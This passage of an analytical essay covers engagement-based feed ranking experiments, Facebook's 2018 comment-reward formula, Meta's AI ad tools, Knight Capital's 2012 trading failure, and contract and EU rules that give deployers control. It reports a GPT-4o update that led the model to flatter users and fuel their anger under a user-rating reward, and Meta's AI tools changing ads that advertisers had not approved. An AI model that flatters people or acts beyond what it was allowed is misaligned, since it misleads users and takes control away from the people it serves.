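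Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better support for the reply explanation when he responded to the study in August 2026, as reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. Bier said that X no longer favored replies in this way and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of the same. The previous month, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. In the invented example, this would raise the friend's score from 0.154 to 0.91, well above the insult's 0.55. The size of the reduction is Bier's own figure, but adding one multiplier is a very easy correction for a company that controls the formula.

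### Buttons and settings

Users can't change the weights, but most platforms give them buttons such as "Not interested" or "Show less". The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's buttons in 2022 with data from more than 22,000 volunteers. "Not interested" prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel", the most effective option, prevented 43%.

One reason for such weak results is that people press these buttons far less often than they watch, click or reply. Milli and colleagues explain that rare signals are harder to predict, so engagement still dominates the ranking even where platforms use both kinds of signal. Companies still have some reason to use feedback from users. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can make users more likely to stay.

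Users can also switch to a chronological feed. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and the Amsterdam ruling against Meta concerned a choice of feed that did not persist. This setting changes far more than a button does, but it may not change attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Switching had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, and no effect on *affective polarization*, meaning hostility towards people who support the opposing party.

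A button or setting works only as long as the company acts on it. The company can leave the button in place but make it ineffective by lowering the weight the ranking system gives it, and users will see no difference on the screen.

### Reranking a feed from outside

A browser extension can reorder a feed after the platform sends it and before the user sees it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one in an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without X's cooperation. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

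When a participant opened the For You feed in Chrome or Edge, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and animosity towards the other party. If a post expressed at least four of them, the extension moved it far down the feed, where the participant could still reach it by scrolling. This added about three seconds when the feed first loaded.

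The two experiments each lasted ten days, and the extension left the feed unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, it then moved hostile posts down, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) in short surveys within the feed and again on the day after the experiment.

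| Change to the feed | Effect within the feed | Effect the day after |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | +3.24 | +2.11 |
| Hostile posts added | −2.56 | −2.48 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in US partisan feeling, a comparison that reflects how slowly the national average moves as much as the size of the effect. The margin of error for the 2.11-point gain runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as expected if hostile posts were the cause. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

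Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by about 4) while scrolling. The researchers could not detect these effects in the final survey. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the warmer feelings lasted.

The experiment covers a case that Byrd's work on trading agents did not. Byrd applied reranking while the agent was still learning, whereas the extension reranked the output of a finished system that its owner kept running as before. The extension needed only the posts, not the platform's scores. It could not promote a post that X never sent, so to add hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other people's feeds.

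Political posts attracted more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. This complicates the usual account of engagement-based ranking, since the algorithm may promote hostile posts partly because they are political. A platform that showed fewer political posts without targeting hostile ones would therefore also show less civil discussion.

The loss of engagement for the platform seems small, but its size is uncertain. The 2024 version found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. According to ScienceBlog, the published version found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports a slight drop in engagement. Even a small drop could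 matter to X because it sells advertising.

Users can also choose what an extension should promote. The tool in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets people set a weight for each basic value and reorders their feed to match. The value-based order had a correlation of only 0.06 with the engagement-based one, so the tool changes the feed a great deal. The tool carries the same risk as ranking by stated preferences. Epstein, who also worked on it, told 404 Media that feeds containing only posts that match a user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

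### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger and longer test of outside reranking. They chose three ranking methods through a competition and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension applied them to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of US users. The 9,386 participants included 2,729 in a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

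The table gives each method's effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations. A negative number means less hostility.

| Method | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
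| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Swapped political posts for ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five. The gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they rated their own party lower. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

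The effect is small and could be due to chance. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and the result for polarization was significant at the 5% level. If the methods had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten tests would reach that level. But the estimates for all five methods pointed towards less polarization, and Piccardi and colleagues had independently found a similar effect.

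Users in the treated groups had worse experiences on social media, scoring 0.038 standard deviations lower on an index of good and bad experiences. The drop came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow. The combination of moving constructive posts up and toxic posts down did not significantly lower the score, so it looks like the best of the five.

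Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The team announced the results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which fits X better than Facebook or Reddit. The rise on X is surprising because an outside change should have reduced time on the site if X's own ranking had already maximized it.

The effect persisted while the extension was running, at least until the last survey in January 2025. Stray and colleagues argue that users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so a platform could keep the benefit by keeping the change. They did not measure what happened after people removed the extension.

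It is difficult to get people to keep using such a tool. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 9,386 both kept it for a week and completed a survey. It also worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones. Browser extensions can alter web pages but not a platform's phone app.

Platforms could probably block the desktop tools as well. The larger experiment's extension ran for six months, but it depended on intercepting the data each site sends to the browser. A company could change the format of that data, detect the extension or ban it in the terms of use. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that Piccardi's team has released its code, so others could repair or adapt it after such a change, though they would also have to pay for the language model that reads the posts.

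### Feeds that users choose

Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build feeds that its users can select, so researchers could compare complete ranking algorithms instead of rearranging what another algorithm had already picked. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

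One feed imitated the engagement-based ranking of the major platforms, and another was reverse-chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of politically extreme accounts that engagement-based ranking tends to amplify. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, this feed did not filter out controversial content or select for a range of political views.

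Both alternatives exposed users to less contentious content than the engagement-based feed and still gave them a positive experience. The engagement-based feed also distorted people's picture of their own network. In MediaCat's *Study*, the researcher William Brady explains that users of that feed tended to think their network disliked the other political side, whether or not it did, and believed it was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was.

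A community that wants a calmer feed on Bluesky therefore needs someone to build and run it, but doesn't need the company's permission for each change. A simple algorithm may be enough, given how well the chronological feed did. The benefit presumably lasts as long as members keep using the feed. Bluesky could restrict outside feeds, but only by giving up part of its own design.

The larger obstacle is that people cannot use a Bluesky feed on Facebook or X. Someone who moves to Bluesky for a better feed leaves behind every contact who stays, so switching is harder for them than for a business changing language models.

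### When the feed changes but attitudes do not

Some of the largest experiments on feeds found no effect on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside researchers to change what users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Different experiments replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, reduced reshared posts, removed political ads or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. According to Stray and colleagues, none detectably changed polarization.

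In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) substantially reduced users' exposure to like-minded sources. This also reduced their exposure to uncivil content and to sources that repeatedly post misinformation, but their attitudes stayed the same.

The amount of politics in the feed may explain part of the difference. Nyhan and colleagues found that little of what Facebook users see is explicitly about politics or news. Piccardi's experiment took place on X and excluded people who saw almost no politics, so 32% of the posts were political. The extension also targeted hostile posts directly, while the Facebook experiments changed the source or order of posts more broadly. A two-point effect among X users who see political posts is compatible with no visible effect among Facebook users in general.

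All of these experiments changed the feeds of only some users while people kept writing posts for the old algorithm, so they could not measure how those people would adapt to a new one. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might find that insults no longer brought them an audience. Stray and colleagues expect the benefits to be larger in that case, which is plausible, but people might also learn to exploit whatever the new ranking measures, as trained systems do.

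There are also reasons to object to a feed that causes no lasting change in attitudes. The users in the Twitter audit did not want the political tweets they were getting, which is a valid complaint even if the tweets did not change their opinions.

### Whether clicks show what people want

The main defense of engagement-based ranking is that it gives people what they choose. Economists often trust what people do (*revealed preferences*) over what they say in surveys (*stated preferences*), because people may describe themselves as they would like to be. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. Milli and colleagues also point to YouTube, where studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through outside links or their own subscriptions. Many people had suspected YouTube's algorithm of leading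 viewers to extreme videos.

This is a serious argument against replacing people's choices with somebody else's idea of a good feed, but it assumes that the platform interprets behavior correctly. A user who replies to an insult wanted to answer it, but the platform can learn very little from that reply about whether the user wants to see more insults. The Bluesky experiment also casts doubt on the assumption, because people on the engagement-based feed saw more toxic posts but, MediaCat reports, did not interact with them more than people on the other feeds did. Brady attributes this to a small group that produces most of the engagement with extreme content, while most people see it passively. The algorithm may therefore be showing the majority what the minority clicks on.

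*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If the same is true of social media, a platform that ranks by clicks may be losing some of its future users, which would help explain why companies have found that using survey answers improves retention.

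## What operators did when live systems caused harm

The feed experiments changed the ranking for some users, while politicians and journalists kept writing for the old algorithm. In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking for everyone, and some publishers and political parties responded with angrier posts. Facebook's staff traced the problem to the new formula and proposed corrections, but the company did not adopt most of them at the time.

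### Facebook's reward for comments

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a way to encourage "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) with friends and family. Research had suggested that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and Zuckerberg expected users to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz report a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked company documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave.

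Facebook used a point system to measure how much interaction a post produced:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The change worked in business terms. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 found that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

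Users were among the first to notice a problem, and many told Facebook in surveys that summer that their feeds had become worse. In the fall, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that white people say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned 480,000 points before multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

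BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. But political parties in several countries described the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but used what worked. A security firm measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, though this followed clashes over Catalan independence and may have had little to do with Facebook's formula.

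Facebook's algorithm favored posts that provoked comments, though nobody at the company had asked for outrage. Publishers then learned to write more of these posts, so people did part of the optimizing. The platform had given publishers no other way to reach the same audience.

Facebook's data scientists proposed several corrections. In April 2019 one of them suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Later the team focused on *downstream MSI*, a part of the formula that promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests on civic and health information, reducing this boost reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two topics in spring 2020, and was already making changes in a few countries,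 including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending the correction. According to her memo on the meeting, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That condition was very hard to meet because MSI counted comments and reshares, so a change that stopped rewarding posts for provoking them would probably lower it. Hagey and Horwitz do not say how much engagement Facebook would have lost. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely users were to comment on or share political content.

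Facebook replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. A spokesperson also told Fox Business, in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. Both points may be true, but neither answers the data scientists' much narrower finding that the formula rewarded outrage. Facebook also had a control that worked in early tests but left it largely unused, while the publishers had no comparable control.

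### Meta's changes to advertisers' pictures

*Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes Advantage+ as Meta's set of automated tools for choosing an ad's audience, placement, budget and content. Some of these tools crop an ad's picture, rewrite its text or generate a new image. In 2025 and 2026, advertisers reported that the tools had changed their ads without permission, sometimes after the advertisers had switched the features off.

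Parisi (2026), in *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers*, reports that customers of the British clothing brand Snag complained about ads that looked artificial, which Meta had generated from Snag's own material. One showed a woman with three legs. Others made models thinner or replaced Black models with white women. Brie Read, Snag's chief executive, said the company had opted out of every AI feature it could, often turning them off one at a time for each new post.

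Snag complained publicly and asked Meta to stop. Meta turned off AI testing for Snag's account and, according to Read, told Snag it had done the same for all advertisers. But in Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative*, a Meta spokesperson described the tests as current practice. The spokesperson said the tests used a small share of ad views and that advertisers could opt out at any time in their account settings. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different features.

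Other advertisers found that opting out did not last. The head of the agency Formada Social wrote that features turned back on when staff copied ads they had already approved. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* reports that bugs turned on features that were off by default, and that one executive said this affected most of their 15 clients. In The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, one agency says a Meta representative offered to check its ads by hand before a major launch, which suggests Meta had not yet fixed the problem.

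In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram ad showing a bicycle with a second pair of handlebars coming out of the saddle. PPC Land's *REI's AI bike ad fiasco reveals a Meta auto-enrollment setting brands missed* (2026) traces the image to a real photograph supplied by the bicycle's maker. REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled it in a personalization tool, which altered the photograph. The ad ran for about a week before public ridicule led REI to remove it and opt out of the tool.

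None of this is good evidence of a discovered strategy. REI's enrollment was a product default that people at Meta chose. Settings that turn themselves back on are a bug, if the advertisers' description is right. Both have a specific cause that Meta could find and change. In a discovered strategy, the system would have learned, for example, that thinner models attract more clicks, and favored them for that reason. The Snag pictures fit that explanation, but an image generator trained mostly on photographs of thin white models could make the same changes without any information about clicks. To tell which explanation is right, Meta would have to compare all the versions the tool generated with those it showed most often.

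The distinction matters less to an advertiser whose customers have already seen the ad. Meta says that AI can make mistakes and that advertisers are responsible for reviewing what it produces. But advertisers can't approve a picture if the public sees it before they do. PPC Land found a control for banning particular words from generated text and a report comparing the performance of original and generated images, but no documented way to protect part of a picture from alteration.

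Agencies therefore check ads that are already running. *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026) describes the routine at Bench Media, an Australian agency. When staff find an unacceptable version, they pause the ad, switch off the feature, restore the approved picture and check the live ad again after republishing. Bench's chief executive, Ori Gold, says this happens often enough to be part of standard quality control, and that the time saved in production can end up being spent on review. Another agency told Gray that Meta had added features to ads built before those features existed, so a single check at launch is not enough.

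The tools can also help. The same agency, Edge Marketing, tested an AI-generated background that left the product and text unchanged. The AI version led to five purchases in a month and the original led to none, but the AI version also received twice the spending. If both versions had worked equally well for the money, there would still have been about a 13% chance that all five purchases came from the AI version.

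Meanwhile, the settings have kept changing. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta stopped letting advertisers choose which of its apps would show an ad. In November, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a case in which Meta took discounts from a shop's website and put them in an ad. The shop had turned promotions off on the original ad, but the copy followed a separate setting in another Meta tool, Commerce Manager. An advertiser that knew about the second setting could have prevented this.

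Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* that Meta's new terms, which took effect on October 30, 2026, make advertisers "solely responsible" for what its AI features create or change, including features that Meta turns on itself. The earlier terms assumed that advertisers chose to use these features. At least one agency, Exverus, had pulled running ads to remove AI-made changes.

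Snag and Formada Social had a control that failed, while REI did not use it because the company did not know it had been enrolled. Moving to another platform may not solve the problem either. Snag was considering TikTok, among others, but Parisi reports that a video game publisher accused TikTok of running AI-generated ads the publisher had not approved, including one it called racist and sexualized.

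### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

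A useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favors candor until the weight on users' ratings passes one third, then favors flattery. A test at a weight of 20% would not have revealed this shift. The case fits the definition of a discovered strategy well, because nobody at OpenAI asked for flattery and the company's written principles for its models discouraged it. The explanation is still tentative, since OpenAI calls it an early assessment and has not published results from training the model without the new signal.

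Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery, so the company was weighing a few testers' impressions against favorable numbers. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The favorable user results were weak evidence of safety, because people who enjoy flattery tend to prefer a flattering model in a trial.

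Users, AI experts and former executives complained after the release, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a *rollback*, replacing the new version with the previous one, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI credits the new instructions with reducing much of the harm but gives no measurements, so their effect is hard to compare with the weak effects of instructions in the cheating tests.

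The rollback worked because OpenAI had kept the old model and could restore it without first working out what had gone wrong. But the rollback only restored the earlier behavior, and OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time. Using ratings without rewarding flattery is a harder problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The experts in Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) saw no easy fix.

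Businesses that built products on the model had fewer options. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) explains that one version sold to developers, "chatgpt-4o-latest", updated automatically to match the newest ChatGPT model, while GPT-4.1 was more stable. A business using chatgpt-4o-latest could add its own instructions against flattery, switch models or wait for OpenAI, but it could not restore the previous model itself. Switching would mean repeating its tests, which could take longer than the four or five days the problem lasted.

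It might not have known there was anything to fix. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it beforehand, and it included little about the changes in its release notes. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complained that there was no way to understand how the model differed from one day to the next. OpenAI has since promised to announce such updates, to test for flattery and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics look good.

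### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's 2012 trading disaster came from a coding fault, not a strategy the system discovered, but it shows how hard it can be to stop a fast system even when its operator badly wants to.

Knight was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. It used a *router* called SMARS, which filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that the router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested the function again.

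In July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The software reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new software to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened that day, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that it had finished.

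In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

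Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the positions exceeded it, which took about a second if they grew at a steady rate. The monitoring tool did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

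Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. It relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the problem, and the router kept sending orders to the market while they worked. Knight could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it, but instead its losses depended on how long the diagnosis took. An automatic control could have enforced the $2 million limit, which a person watching a screen could hardly have done. Another could have halted the router when the orders leaving it didn't match those entering it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

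Knight tried going back to its previous software, a step that later worked for OpenAI, but this made things worse. According to the SEC, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had it during the incident. The old version on those servers contained Power Peg, so further customer orders carrying the reused signal started the same runaway trading there. A rollback is safe only if the old version still works in current conditions, and Knight had not tested Power Peg for years.

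Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for breaking a rule that requires brokers to control such risks. According to a press release on the settlement (SEC, 2013), Knight had mostly used its reviews to list its existing controls and confirm that they worked, instead of asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight needed an automatic stop for the router but had never built one.

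### Inability and unwillingness

The table separates the parties in each case, because one may have a lever that another lacks.

| Who wanted or could make the change | Lever | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Lower the reward for chains of reshares | Worked in early tests, largely unused |
| Publishers on Facebook | Write different posts | Available, but cost them their audience |
| Snag and Formada Social | Switch off AI features | Failed |
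| REI | Leave the AI program | Unused until after the harm |
| OpenAI | Delay the update or restore the old model | Unused before release, worked afterwards |
| Businesses on the newest GPT-4o | Change instructions or switch models | Available, but no way to roll back |
| Knight Capital | Go back to the old software | Made the runaway trading worse |
| Knight Capital | Halt the router automatically | Missing |

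Facebook is the clearest case of unwillingness. Its staff had identified the problem and tested a remedy, but its chief executive set a condition that protected engagement. Knight is the clearest case of inability, since it was losing its own money and had a strong reason to stop. But Knight couldn't stop its system that morning because over the years it had decided not to build or test the necessary controls. A company's inability to stop a system can therefore result from its earlier unwillingness to pay for safeguards.

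One company's choice can also leave another unable to act. Meta could make an advertiser's refusal permanent, or ask for approval before showing an altered picture. As long as it does neither, the advertiser can only keep checking. The reported bug may well have been an honest mistake, but Meta chose to enroll advertisers automatically and to make them responsible for features they had not turned on.

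The companies also had different reasons to act. ChatGPT's users complained directly to OpenAI, which could restore the old model and acted within days. Facebook's ranking did much of its harm to public debate, while the company benefited from the extra comments. This comparison probably makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because OpenAI gave up only one recent update, whereas Facebook's staff were asking the company to weaken a measure around which it had reorganized its main product.

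### How far the accounts can be trusted

The Facebook memos are strong evidence of what staff believed and who made the decision, because staff did not write them for the public. They are weaker evidence that the formula made people angrier, because the researchers' conclusions appear without the full analysis and the parties' estimates describe their own posts. Readers also see only the leaked material that the reporters selected. CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) notes that the newspaper did not explain how it obtained the documents. CJR also quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, who said the company's research teams had run into the power of its growth and policy teams. His statement supports the account of why the remedies stalled.

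Trade reporters have screenshots and named advertisers to establish that particular ads went wrong, and Meta's spokespeople have not publicly disputed the examples. But the reporters cannot establish how common the problem is, because advertisers with a grievance are more likely to talk. An executive at Iced Media, an agency with many large beauty brands, told Parisi that she had seen no other ads run without the advertiser's consent. Outsiders also cannot easily prove that a setting turned itself back on. The same executive described having to uncheck many small menus, so some advertisers may have missed one. Meta's record of changes to each account could show which happened.

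OpenAI's account is most credible when the company admits embarrassing facts, such as that it overrode its testers' doubts. Its explanation of the causes is less useful because outsiders cannot retrain the model to check it. The Knight order is the most detailed of these sources and came from a regulator's investigation, although Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The regulator could trace the loss to an incomplete software installation and a piece of code moved seven years earlier, partly because Knight's router had no learned behavior to explain.

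## Contracts and regulations that give deployers control

Knight Capital paid its penalty because US law requires brokers to control their trading systems. Most other deployers have no comparable rule to follow or to cite when a supplier refuses a request. Their contracts determine what they can demand, and small customers usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### What standard terms leave out

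Standard terms hold the customer responsible for the results. Since October 2026, Meta's terms have done so even for features that Meta turns on itself. OpenAI's 2025 terms for business customers make the customer responsible for judging whether an answer is accurate and suitable. They also cap either side's liability for most claims at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. A business that spends $500 a month could therefore recover at most about $6,000 on such a claim, however much a bad answer had cost it.

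Suppliers also reserve the right to change the product. Language model companies soften this by offering dated versions that stay the same until the company retires them. A customer that *pins* such a version avoids surprises like the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That may be long enough to test the replacement, but not to find another supplier if it fails.

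Advertisers have no equivalent. Meta does not let them keep using last month's delivery algorithm, and that option would be harder to offer than a pinned language model because all advertisers compete in the same auctions. An advertiser can leave at any time, but it can't take what the platform has learned about who responds to the advertiser's ads. It also has no right to test delivery without paying for the views, or to see the results by race.

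### Model contracts for public buyers

Public authorities buy on a larger scale and can write their own terms. They can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which the Commission describes as a working document and not its official position. *High-risk* is the EU's legal category for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit.

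Under these clauses, the supplier must test the system against preset measures and thresholds, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. It must document "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the trade-offs it made. The buyer's staff must be able to override or reverse any output and to stop the system safely. The supplier keeps logs, and an optional clause lets the buyer read them in real time.

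The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The buyer pays for the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, pays the supplier a reasonable fee for cooperating. A supplier that doesn't fix the defects by the buyer's deadline is in default.

These terms are much better than an advertiser's, but they have gaps that matter for discovered strategies. No clause lets the buyer keep a version it has tested. A new version counts as a substantial modification only if the supplier did not foresee the change in its original assessment and the change affects compliance or the system's purpose. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, and an update that subtle might not qualify, in which case it would not trigger a new audit.

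The supplier also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must take corrective action only if there is a breach of the clauses, and a buyer's disapproval isn't a breach. An agency that wanted women and men to see its ads equally often would have to write that into the contract's annexes before signing. It can't do this for a strategy nobody has foreseen, as the theory of incomplete contracts would predict. The indemnity covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and "equivalent rights", so it may not cover the buyer's own losses from a harmful strategy.

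The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update very minor and complains that the official commentary hardly explains how to put the clauses into practice. The clauses may still have influence beyond government, as an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes them as an emerging standard for contracts between private companies. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk.

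US federal guidance focuses more on leaving a supplier. M-25-22, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, directs agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor by securing terms for moving their data and models elsewhere. It also encourages them to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features, a protection REI lacked when Meta enrolled it in a personalization tool.

An executive order from July 2025 goes further for language models. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor breached it and didn't fix the breach, the vendor must pay for removing the model. The order is meant to make vendors follow its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, so it doesn't protect any other values an agency may have. But the payment term is useful in itself, and a private buyer could copy it. A contract with both the European rights to test and audit and the American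 terms that help a buyer leave would be stronger than one based on either source alone.

### Rights that EU law will add in 2027

The EU's AI Act will give deployers of high-risk systems some of these rights without negotiation. The Act calls the developer the *provider*. Four of its articles matter most here.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Instructions that cover accuracy, known risks, planned changes and how to read the logs |
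| 14 | Developer | A design that lets people disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system safely |
| 25 | Companies along the supply chain | A written agreement giving a developer the information and technical access it needs from suppliers of components |
| 26 | Deployer | Trained overseers with real authority, monitoring, logs kept for at least six months, and suspension of use if the system poses a serious risk |

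Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the developer's duties. A company that fine-tuned a hiring system to remove a bias might therefore have to produce the documentation and assessments it had expected from its supplier. This is reasonable, since the company has changed how the system behaves, but it makes it more expensive for deployers to gain control by modifying the system itself.

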